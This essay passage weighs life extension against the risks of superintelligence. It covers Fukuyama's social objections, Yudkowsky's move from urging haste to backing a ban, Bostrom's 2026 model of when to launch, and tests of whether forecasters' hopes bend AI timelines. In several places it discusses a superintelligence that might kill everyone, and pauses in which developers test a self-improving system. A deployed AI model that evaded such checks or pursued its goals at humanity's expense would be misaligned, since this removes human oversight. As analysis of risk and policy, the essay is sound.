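In *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research*, Fukuyama and Bailey (2003) debated the question in Washington. Fukuyama is a political scientist best known for *The End of History*, and Ronald Bailey was the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Fukuyama accepted that a longer life is good for the person who lives it, but his main concern was the effect on everyone else. He called life extension a "negative externality", something that is rational for each individual but has harmful effects on society. He argued that societies adapt partly because one generation replaces another, since people form their view of the world when they are young and seldom give it up. As an example, he said that only people over 65 still voted Communist in the former Soviet Union.

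The arithmetic is on his side. In a population of constant size $N$ with an average lifespan of $L$ years, the number of births per year is

$$B = \frac{N}{L}.$$

A stable population of eight billion would have 100 million births a year if people lived to 80, but only 16 million if they lived to 500. Over 20 years, newcomers would replace 4% of the population instead of 25%. Children under 18 would make up less than 4% of the population, compared with more than a fifth with 80-year lives. In "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" (2003), Kass predicted that a world of longevity would be increasingly "hostile to children".

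How much this would slow social change depends on why old people rarely change their minds. Fukuyama, in *Against Life Extension*, lists rigid opinions among the "cognitive debilities" that come with age. If he is right, a treatment that kept brains young might cure them. Kass's explanation is harder to answer, because he thought that experience itself wears people down, however healthy they are, until little surprises them and injustice no longer makes them angry. Nobody has lived to 150 in good health, so we don't know whether this would happen. Bostrom allowed that Beethoven and Goethe, if still alive, might be "rigid old grumps", but thought they might instead have grown far beyond what we can imagine.

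Bailey answered that competition already lets younger people get past the old. Bill Gates started his own company instead of working his way up at IBM, and elections let people in their forties become president. A blogger at Econlib also pointed out that newcomers can start rival firms. This is a good answer for business but a poor one for dictatorships, since Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died. Elections don't fully solve the problem either. The Atlantic's *What Happens When We All Live to 100?* warns that the old may come to dominate politics and vote themselves benefits that the young must pay for. Term limits and later pensions would help, but long-lived voters would have to approve them.

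Even so, letting people die to speed up reform is an extreme remedy. If it were justified, shortening lives today would be justified too. *Against Immortality*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a case in which everyone can press a button once a year for one more youthful year, and you have a button that disables theirs. Many people might decline the extra years and still refuse to take them from their neighbours. Fukuyama likewise told Bailey that he was not arguing for blocking or regulating anything.

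He also fears that medicine will keep bodies going longer than brains, and said that about half of people have some form of Alzheimer's by 85. That is a reason to doubt that anyone can make the pill, but not to refuse it, since the pill adds only healthy years.

On overpopulation, Bailey cited Olshansky's calculation that if everyone became immortal tomorrow and fertility followed its projected trend, there would be about 13 billion people in 2100. That looks much too low. In 2003 the world had 6.3 billion people and about 130 million births a year, a number that has hardly changed since. If nobody had died after 2003, births at that rate would bring the population to about 19 billion by 2100. Bailey was right that society would have decades to adjust, but the adjustment would be much larger than he suggested.

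In the long run, whether a world without ageing becomes crowded depends on how many children people have. If nobody dies and each woman has 1.5 children, every generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, and the population levels off at four times the size of the first generation. With two children per woman, the population grows by the same number each generation, without limit. Aaronson expected that people would always multiply until resources ran short again. This isn't inevitable, since birth rates have fallen nearly everywhere as countries grew richer, but a world without ageing would have to keep them low to avoid crowding.

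The remaining worry is about equality. In Walker's interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama says that altering human nature could unsettle human rights, because people might dispute who counts as human. That is a reasonable fear about genetic redesign but a weak objection to long life, since nobody doubts that centenarians are human.

Unequal access is a more practical problem. Kass asked whether it would be "the ultimate injustice" to divide the world into mortals and immortals. The rich would also have longer to accumulate wealth. A million dollars that earns 3% a year above inflation becomes $4.4 million in 50 years but about $370 million in 200, and an owner who doesn't die never has to divide it among heirs. Bostrom answered that everyone should have access, and that this is a reason to move faster. It is also a reason to tax large fortunes. But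 the complaint about access assumes that long life is good. Kass saw this and compared the complaint to that of a diner who objects that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small.

### How much of the premise survives

| Objection | If one person takes the pill | If everyone takes it | Under permanent immortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life needs a deadline | Weak, since death is still possible | Weak | Strong |
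| Only mortals can give their lives | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies fully |
| Boredom | Costs ten years at most | Costs ten years at most | Could last forever |
| Becoming someone else | Each dose is a fresh choice | Each dose is a fresh choice | One choice binds every later self |
| Stalled generational change | Negligible | Serious | Serious |
| Overpopulation, or very few children | Negligible | Serious | Worse, because nobody ever leaves |
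| Unequal access | Serious if others can't get it | Solved | Depends on who gets it |

Someone can therefore reject endless life and still accept the value premise, which concerns only involuntary death. The social objections remain, but they are about how to share jobs, power and room for children, and they don't show that it is good for anyone to die at 85.

The argument for the Singularity is weaker if endless life has only finite value. If its value were infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would outweigh every ordinary good deed. A finite benefit has to be weighed against other ways of doing good. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of giving eight billion people ten healthy years each would add 80,000 years of life on average, about as much as saving 1,300 infants who would each live another 60 years. That is a large benefit, but a good children's charity can match it.

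The other weakness is that a modest extension of life may not require superintelligence. Halving death rates at every age would add about eight years, nearly as much as one dose of the pill, and ordinary medicine might achieve that. Only someone who wants to keep taking the pill for centuries needs ageing to stop, and so has a strong reason to hope for superintelligence.

Such a person should also care how an AI's makers describe its goal. A machine that simply prevented death might never let anyone stop living. Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal avoided this because his AI would prevent only deaths that people had not chosen.

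## Whether the daily death toll justifies hurry

If involuntary death is a great evil, 150,000 deaths a day look like a reason to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. But hurrying may also make it more likely to kill people instead of saving them. Yudkowsky began by urging everyone to hurry and now wants governments to stop AI development. Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety matters far more than speed, and in 2026 he published calculations that mostly favour moving fast.

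### From haste to a ban

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, told an email list about his new web page on the Singularity. The page's "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*).

His argument at the time, which he reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, did not depend on the death toll. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, nothing we do matters, so we can ignore that case. If it does have a meaning, people have failed to find it in thousands of years of trying, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us. And if the superintelligence wiped us out, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was.

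The last step relies on his early belief that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. But a superintelligence could be very good at pursuing a worthless goal, and then nothing of value would make up for our deaths.

By 1998 Yudkowsky was less sure that he would survive the Singularity, but he wanted it just as much. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he took the view that humanity's death might be acceptable if it created something greater, which he later repeated in the *Principles*. He thought some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" He added that his commitment stayed about the same whether he put the chances of the darker possibilities at 0% or 90%. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2001 that stopping the daily deaths had driven him from the start, because someone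 whose main aim is to save lives should care a great deal whether the chance of killing everyone is 0% or 90%.

Yudkowsky had a better reason for haste in March 1999, when he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, mainly because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology. If that estimate was right, even an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone would have improved our prospects. He concluded that he could not be "picky" about which kind of Singularity to accept. A list member called den Otter thought Yudkowsky overrated the danger of nanotechnology and underrated that of superintelligence. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself, and he proposed moving to Mars in the meantime.

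In January 2001, Yudkowsky conceded that friendliness might take extra effort. By then he had also moved his expected date for the Singularity up from 2025 to 2008, which left about seven years to do the work.

*Creating Friendly AI*, published that June, was Yudkowsky's first long attempt at the work, but it still argued against slowing down. Computers were getting faster every year, and with enough computing power even a mediocre programmer might be able to build an AI. Faster computers would not make it easier to build a friendly one, so delay would give the job to less capable people. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to fail, because Congress would require crude "Asimov laws" and no court could check whether an AI's goals were sound. A ban would leave the field to governments and groups that ignored it.

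The only delay he wanted was a short one at the end, which he called a "controlled ascent". If an AI that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day suddenly makes 50,000, it should stop improving itself and call its programmers, who would check its goals before letting it continue. The pause had to be brief, or a less careful project might get ahead.

This case for speed was reasonable if making AI friendly was fairly easy. Yudkowsky predicted that even a very rushed project would need at least ten times as much programming for the rest of the AI as for its friendliness. If friendliness is the harder problem, faster progress only means reaching superintelligence before solving it.

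He later decided it was much harder than he had thought. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalled that he hadn't wanted to slow down "with so many lives at stake". He wrote that nature does not accept excuses, however righteous, meaning that a good reason to hurry does not make hurrying any less dangerous.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on making AI friendly first would lose the race. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that getting there faster is pointless unless your plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky added that people who feared losing the race were using that fear to skip problems he considered fatal. Legg was right that one cautious group achieves little if everyone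 else carries on, but that is a reason to slow everyone down.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms, because they think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. Yudkowsky had already written in 2002 that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence. He still hopes for a transhumanist future, but now thinks it is much harder to reach.

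### What a year's delay costs

A year's delay leads to about 55 million deaths, or 0.67% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Hurrying to bring the Singularity one year closer is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the risk of killing everyone by less than 0.67 percentage points. At that threshold, the expected number of lives lost equals the number saved.

This calculation assumes that success ends all death at once, that only people now alive count, and that every life counts equally. It also assumes that the risk was close to zero to begin with. If a fraction $h$ of people die each year and the risk is already $p$, a year's head start helps only if the superintelligence turns out well, so the rise that cancels it is

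$$\Delta = h\,(1-p).$$

If the risk from superintelligence is 50%, an increase of only 0.33 percentage points cancels the benefit of developing it a year sooner. People who already consider superintelligence very dangerous should therefore require a smaller safety gain to justify each year of waiting, because developing it sooner is less likely to save anyone.

| Assumption changed | Rise in risk that cancels a year gained |
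|---|---|
| None | 0.67 points |
| Cures take ten years to arrive after the superintelligence does | 0.72 points |
| The risk is already 50% | 0.33 points |
| Success gives each person only ten more years, and years of life count instead of lives | 0.13 points |
| A trillion future people count too | 0.005 points |

A ten-year wait between superintelligence and cures makes little difference to the case for hurry, because building superintelligence a year earlier would still bring the cures a year earlier. The number of years the cures add to people's lives matters much more. If they add centuries, an 85-year-old who dies the year before they arrive loses about as much as a child would. If they add ten years, the 85-year-old loses ten, while extinction would take about fifty from the average person, who already expected to live another forty. Most of the case for hurry therefore depends on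 radical life extension, since ordinary medical progress would justify only about a fifth as much added risk.

The last row modestly assumes that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year. Even so, a rise in risk of about one in 18,000 would outweigh a year of deaths.

The amount of risk worth taking to reach the Singularity sooner also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so for her own sake she should accept at most 0.07 percentage points of extra risk to reach it a year earlier. An 82-year-old with a 5% chance should accept up to five points. But if cures took another ten years to arrive after the Singularity, he probably wouldn't live to receive them, and hurrying would do him much less good.

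These figures can't settle whether hurrying is right, because they don't measure how much risk a year of haste adds. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought haste reduced the risk, so he had nothing to trade off. Given the same daily death toll, he now thinks haste raises the risk enormously.

### Astronomical waste

Counting future people seems at first to make hurrying far more urgent. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could be simulated on computers, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second. By comparison, 150,000 deaths a day is a tiny number, and a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should apparently do everything to speed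 up technology.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He therefore summed up the utilitarian's duty as "Minimize existential risk!" Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

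According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss caused by delay, but writers now often use it for the loss that extinction would cause.

The argument is very strong for anyone who thinks that a happy person never coming into existence is a loss comparable to a death. Many people disagree, and think we should make people happy but have no duty to create more of them. Bostrom considered a version of this view on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives. He called this a huge disaster, but one on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

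The possibility of immortality gives someone who counts only existing people a reason to want speed. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to a Singularity or a breakthrough against ageing within our lifetimes. If living people might then enjoy billions of years of experience, even a 1% chance would be worth an enormous amount to them. They would benefit only if humanity survives and they are still alive when the breakthrough comes, so someone who counts only existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. The reason for speed is much weaker if a life of a billion years is only somewhat better than one of a thousand, and Bostrom admitted that he did not know how the value of such lives grows with their length.

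### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out this second case in detail. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play goes home safe, while we are all going to die anyway, and he puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die soon without surgery.

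He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 more years to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives 1,400 more years. If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

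"Never" is an unattractive alternative that few people propose, so he then asks how long to wait. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If $p_0$ is the risk of launching today, $r$ is the rate at which research reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

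If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, it gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
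| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast research finishes soon and very slow research is hardly worth waiting for. The risk remaining at launch is still large. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

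These short waits depend heavily on a simplified death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the rate of 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites. He chose it because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but in reality most of those deaths are decades away. The simplification hardly affects the choice between now and never, but it greatly affects a choice between this year and next, because it places deaths much too early and so overstates the harm of waiting. With the real death rate, and allowing for the ageing of people now alive, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about ten years.

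Bostrom also tests several other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the same eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because distant centuries count for little. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once. Risk aversion lengthens the waits, while giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens them, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

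Bostrom's most useful refinement divides the wait into two parts. Before anyone can build a superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months of this second stage, good progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan resembles Yudkowsky's controlled ascent.

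During the pause, the developers would test the system repeatedly, launching soon if it kept passing and waiting longer if it kept failing. But in Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes each test nine times in ten, so a few passes would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

The plan is also hard to carry out because it calls for a pause when the temptation to skip it is greatest. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so none could stop alone for a year and stay ahead. If people hurried through the first stage and then failed to pause, they would take on the extra risk without the safety research meant to justify it.

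### Whose surgery it is

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views about AI, wrote an angry reply, *Full speed ahead!*, which objects that a surgeon asks the patient first. He thinks that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects that if you asked people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

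The consent problem is worse on a more general reading that Bostrom suggests in his footnotes, where the risk is the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. His first model then treats a 96% chance of killing everyone the same as killing a randomly chosen 96% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Both raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept the second plan, so most people must care about something besides the average.

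Others raised a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where one commenter credited it to the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit. The objection is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for family roughly cancels out, because people who want more time for their grandchildren also want a quick rescue for their grandparents. That answer works for relatives, but nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue after one's own death.

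Bostrom doubted that this wish is strong, since governments spend far more on current voters than on the distant future. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all, and pointed to countries' long-term plans for nuclear waste. The critic's argument is stronger. If each of a trillion future people counts for only 1% as much as someone alive today, together they add the equivalent of ten billion lives to the 8.2 billion already at stake. The rise in risk that would cancel the benefit of gaining a year then falls from 0.67 percentage points to 0.3.

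Another commenter pointed out that death is not the worst possible outcome, since a few powerful people might use a superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that such people would have no economic use for servants, and the commenter answered that rulers have often enjoyed dominating people for its own sake. Bostrom's model doesn't include this outcome, and adding it would lower the acceptable risk, because living for centuries under such a ruler would be worse than dying.

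Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to save people alive today. One noted that the same reasoning favours cryonics, which might also give people a very long life and could not kill everyone if it failed. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but pointed out that very few people have signed up to be frozen. In the paper he imagines that medicine is about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer superintelligence than would die during a ten-year wait now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models.

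Bostrom told his critics that he was working out what follows from the view that only existing people count, as philosophers often do, not defending it. In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors, and that a companion analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction "might never get done". Häggström considers this evasive, since politicians and executives may remember the comparison to surgery and forget the qualifications. His worry is fair, but it is not an objection to the calculation, which is useful to anyone who wants to know how much the promise of long life could justify.

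### The dispute over speed

The two sides in 2026 disagree more about how to reach superintelligence than about whether to reach it. In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group whose scenario *AI 2027* the American vice-president had read, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the proposal's six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever. They want to slow research, force AI laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, so that the world is ready for superintelligence when it comes.

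Suppose the Singularity would arrive in 2030 but is delayed by ten years. At the present death rate, about 550 million people would die during the delay, or 6.7% of everyone alive. If the risk of killing everyone in 2030 were 20%, waiting would still leave more of today's population alive on average, as long as it brought the risk below about 14%. That is a fairly modest reduction for ten years of work, and anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should accept a much smaller one.

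The more serious objections to a pause are that it could increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret military programmes or to the least cooperative countries. Computers and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, making progress explosive when the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce a pause. Yudkowsky made the first two arguments in 2001, against the kind of ban he now supports. Both still apply, and a ban would need to cover chips and algorithms as well as AI itself, as his does.

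A pause might also never end. Each year's leaders might prefer to put off such a frightening decision for one more year, and everyone now alive would then die waiting. A 10% chance of this would be about as bad for existing people as 15 years of ordinary delay. This risk is a good reason to give a pause a fixed end date or clear conditions for ending it, and the AI Futures Project does give a date, 2040.

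The people in charge of AI may have selfish reasons to go faster. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but he found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. A better safety technique might therefore not make the world safer, because such people could use it to launch sooner.

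Häggström fears that Amodei will take encouragement from Bostrom's paper. He criticizes Amodei for ending a 2026 essay on the dangers of AI with the words "We have no time to lose". In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei calls for courage in the face of those dangers and doesn't mention daily deaths, so it is weak evidence that the death toll drives him. Häggström thinks that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Häggström, who is 58, would rather take his chances with old age than with a superintelligence that someone launched without asking him.

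## Whether the wish for immortality distorts the forecasts

The timing premise is that people can create a superintelligence within the lifetimes of people now living. Around 2000, many of those who believed this most firmly also hoped that a superintelligence would save them from death, and critics suspected that this hope had determined the dates they predicted.

The suspicion that the wish for immortality distorts the forecasts combines three charges. The first is that people believe in an early Singularity because they want one. The second is that their belief resembles a religious salvation story, in which a great day is coming that will end death. The third is that the Singularity won't come when they say it will. Critics have often made the first two charges as if they proved the third.

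### What a motive can tell us

A patient may feel sure that her biopsy will be clear only because she can't bear to think otherwise. Her hopes have no effect on her cells, so the biopsy may still be clear, but her confidence is no evidence that it will be.

The same holds for forecasts, and one can put numbers on it. Suppose you give superintelligence by 2045 a 20% chance, and then ask an expert who says "yes" 80% of the time if it is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Bayes's rule says

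$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{yes, if it is coming})}{P(\text{yes, if it is not})}.$$

His "yes" multiplies the odds by four and raises your estimate from 20% to 50%. Now suppose that half the time hope makes him say "yes" without looking at the evidence. He then says it 90% of the time if superintelligence is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't, so his "yes" raises your estimate only to about 27%. If hope decided every answer, your estimate would stay at 20%. It would never fall below 20% unless you had already relied on people like him to arrive at that figure.

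Wishful thinking is a reason to discount a believer's testimony, but it isn't evidence against the belief or the arguments for it. Anyone can check whether computers double in speed every eighteen months, regardless of how long they hope to live.

In the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, as Horgan had done. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", which he said never works. He argued that whether a self-improving AI takes off or fizzles depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people would be escapist either way. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in your closet, which you find out by opening the door and looking.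 He suggested evidence to examine, such as chess programs, which did not run into diminishing returns once they had passed the best human players.

He is right about the logic, but "never" is too strong. Many forecasters give no checkable argument, so their motives are among the few things a listener can use to judge their forecasts.

Forecasters' motives can also push their dates later. In October 2001 Eugene Leitl, a member of one of the email lists, said that a forecaster who predicts 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home, or "into the dewar", the flask that holds a frozen cryonics patient. Yudkowsky agreed that some people can't bear to look foolish, and thought this led them to plan for 2040 when they should plan for a much earlier date.

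### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues expected to upload their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted this, and found that each predicted date matched the year the person would turn seventy. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

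Kelly took up the idea in 2007 in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The "point" is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

With a researcher's help, Kelly charted all the predictions of the Singularity he could find against the forecasters' birth dates. In half of the cases, the forecaster would still be alive at the predicted date if he lived to 100. This only weakly supports a law about "most" predictions, since half is not a majority and few people reach 100. Kelly's chart also listed Yudkowsky's prediction as 2005, the first year of a range that ran to 2020.

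Kelly's law is also a much weaker claim than the pattern Maes reported. A 25-year-old who expects to live to 80 fits the law if he predicts any date in the next 55 years, whether or not he cares about immortality. Kelly even suggested a possible innocent explanation, that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death. Maes's pattern, with dates bunched just before each person's expected death, would be far more suspicious, because progress in computing doesn't depend on when a particular forecaster will die.

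### Testing the law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the bunching hypothesis in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die.

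If Maes's pattern held, most of the 55 dates would be close to the forecaster's expected death. Only 12, or 22%, were within five years of it. In an earlier and smaller version of the analysis, *AI timeline predictions*, the figure was 6 out of 37.

Armstrong and Sotala did not work out how many matches to expect by chance. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, a ten-year window would contain one in six, or about nine of the 55. The twelve matches found are not clearly more than nine, so any effect is small.

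If people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, someone ten years older should predict a wait about ten years shorter. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that in a later version of the same data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017. Age therefore explains almost none of the variation in the waits (about 0.03%).

These results refute Maes's pattern for predictions of human-level AI. They are weaker evidence about people who hope that technology will save their lives. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from death, whereas uploading, which Maes had asked about, might. If hope affects predicted dates, it should have the most effect on those for technologies that could save the predictor's life. Nobody seems to have repeated Maes's survey and kept the data.

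The database does show a different pattern, with 34 of the 95 dates falling between 16 and 25 years ahead. The cynical explanation is career interest rather than a wish for immortality. A date that far off makes the work sound important now, and nobody can prove it wrong before the forecaster retires.

The paper also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but that finding rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each prediction was made, but they took it to show whether the person was an expert, so Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of the predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with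 27% among other AI researchers. The first group may be more hopeful because they want to succeed, but the figures would look the same if they had chosen that work because they already thought success was near.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a better reason than forecasters' hopes to distrust all such dates. People can predict fairly well when steady work will finish a job, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote that mathematicians rarely try to predict when such problems will be solved, and that the age of this one suggested a solution was probably not close. If AI also needs new ideas, they wrote, its arrival is even harder to predict because nobody knows what those ideas are.

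### Kurzweil's dates

| Forecast | Predicted date | Age the forecaster would turn that year | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | 84 | missed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 61–86 | open |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI | 2029 | 81 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: Singularity | 2045 | 97 | open |
| Yudkowsky, before 2001: Singularity | 2025 | 46 | missed |
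| Yudkowsky, January 2001: Singularity | 2008 | 29 | missed |

Kurzweil is the critics' favourite example. He was born in February 1948, and Kelly joked in 2008 that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day to live to 97 and reach the Singularity. But an American man of Kurzweil's age in 2005 could expect to live to about 80. If he had based his forecast on his own life expectancy, he should have chosen about 2027. His actual forecast of 2045 fits the law only if, as Kelly assumed, everyone lives to 100.

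Kurzweil's other dates better fit the idea that a wish for immortality distorts his forecasts. He would turn 81 in 2029, the year he predicted for human-level AI, and 84 in 2032, when he expects medicine to reach escape velocity. A critic can fairly say that his survival depends on these dates. But Kurzweil has made so many dated predictions that some were bound to fall near the end of his life.

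He also had an argument that others could inspect. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026) reports that he reasoned in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive when computers reached a certain speed, which he expected in 2029. The weak point is the choice of speed. Estimates of the computing power that a human mind needs have differed by a factor of a thousand, as Bostrom's and Moravec's did. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 15 years if computers double in speed every eighteen months. An honest forecaster could therefore have picked a date 15 years earlier or later from the same curve, and hope could easily have influenced that choice.

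Kurzweil has not changed either date since, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September 2026 that he still holds to them. He has therefore not postponed the dates as they approached. Wishful thinking could still have shaped them, because his expected year of death has hardly changed either, so a wish to live that long would have given him little reason to move them.

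Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks far better now than it did in 1999, because AI has improved so fast. It is now a reasonable forecast, and some people think it cautious. The economist John Quiggin disagrees. In October 2026 he reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, under the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away" (Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*). The comparison fits the old predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database, but not Kurzweil's forecast, which has stayed at 2029 since 1999 and is now three years away.

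His medical forecasts have done worse. He expected the biotechnology revolution to have its full effect by 2020, and it did not. This pattern fits AI Impacts' suggestion that hope most distorts predictions of when a rescue will come. But biology is also slower than software for reasons unrelated to hope, so the pattern is only weak evidence of wishful thinking.

Vinge expected the Singularity by 2030, though he would have been more comfortable with it a thousand years away. Kurzweil longed for it and put it in 2045. Two men are a tiny sample, but the one who wanted the Singularity more predicted the later date.

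### Yudkowsky's dates

In January 2001, Yudkowsky, then 21, announced that he had moved his forecast for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. He could expect to live into the 2050s, so both dates fell well within his expected lifetime and neither fits Maes's pattern. The change might have mattered more to his grandparents, whom he hoped to keep alive until the Singularity.

When asked the next day what had changed, Yudkowsky gave four reasons. He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a network of ordinary computers. He had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence. Nanotechnology and several other fields had advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had stopped wondering how absurd it was to think he would ever collect a state pension and started asking what he needed to get done before the Singularity.

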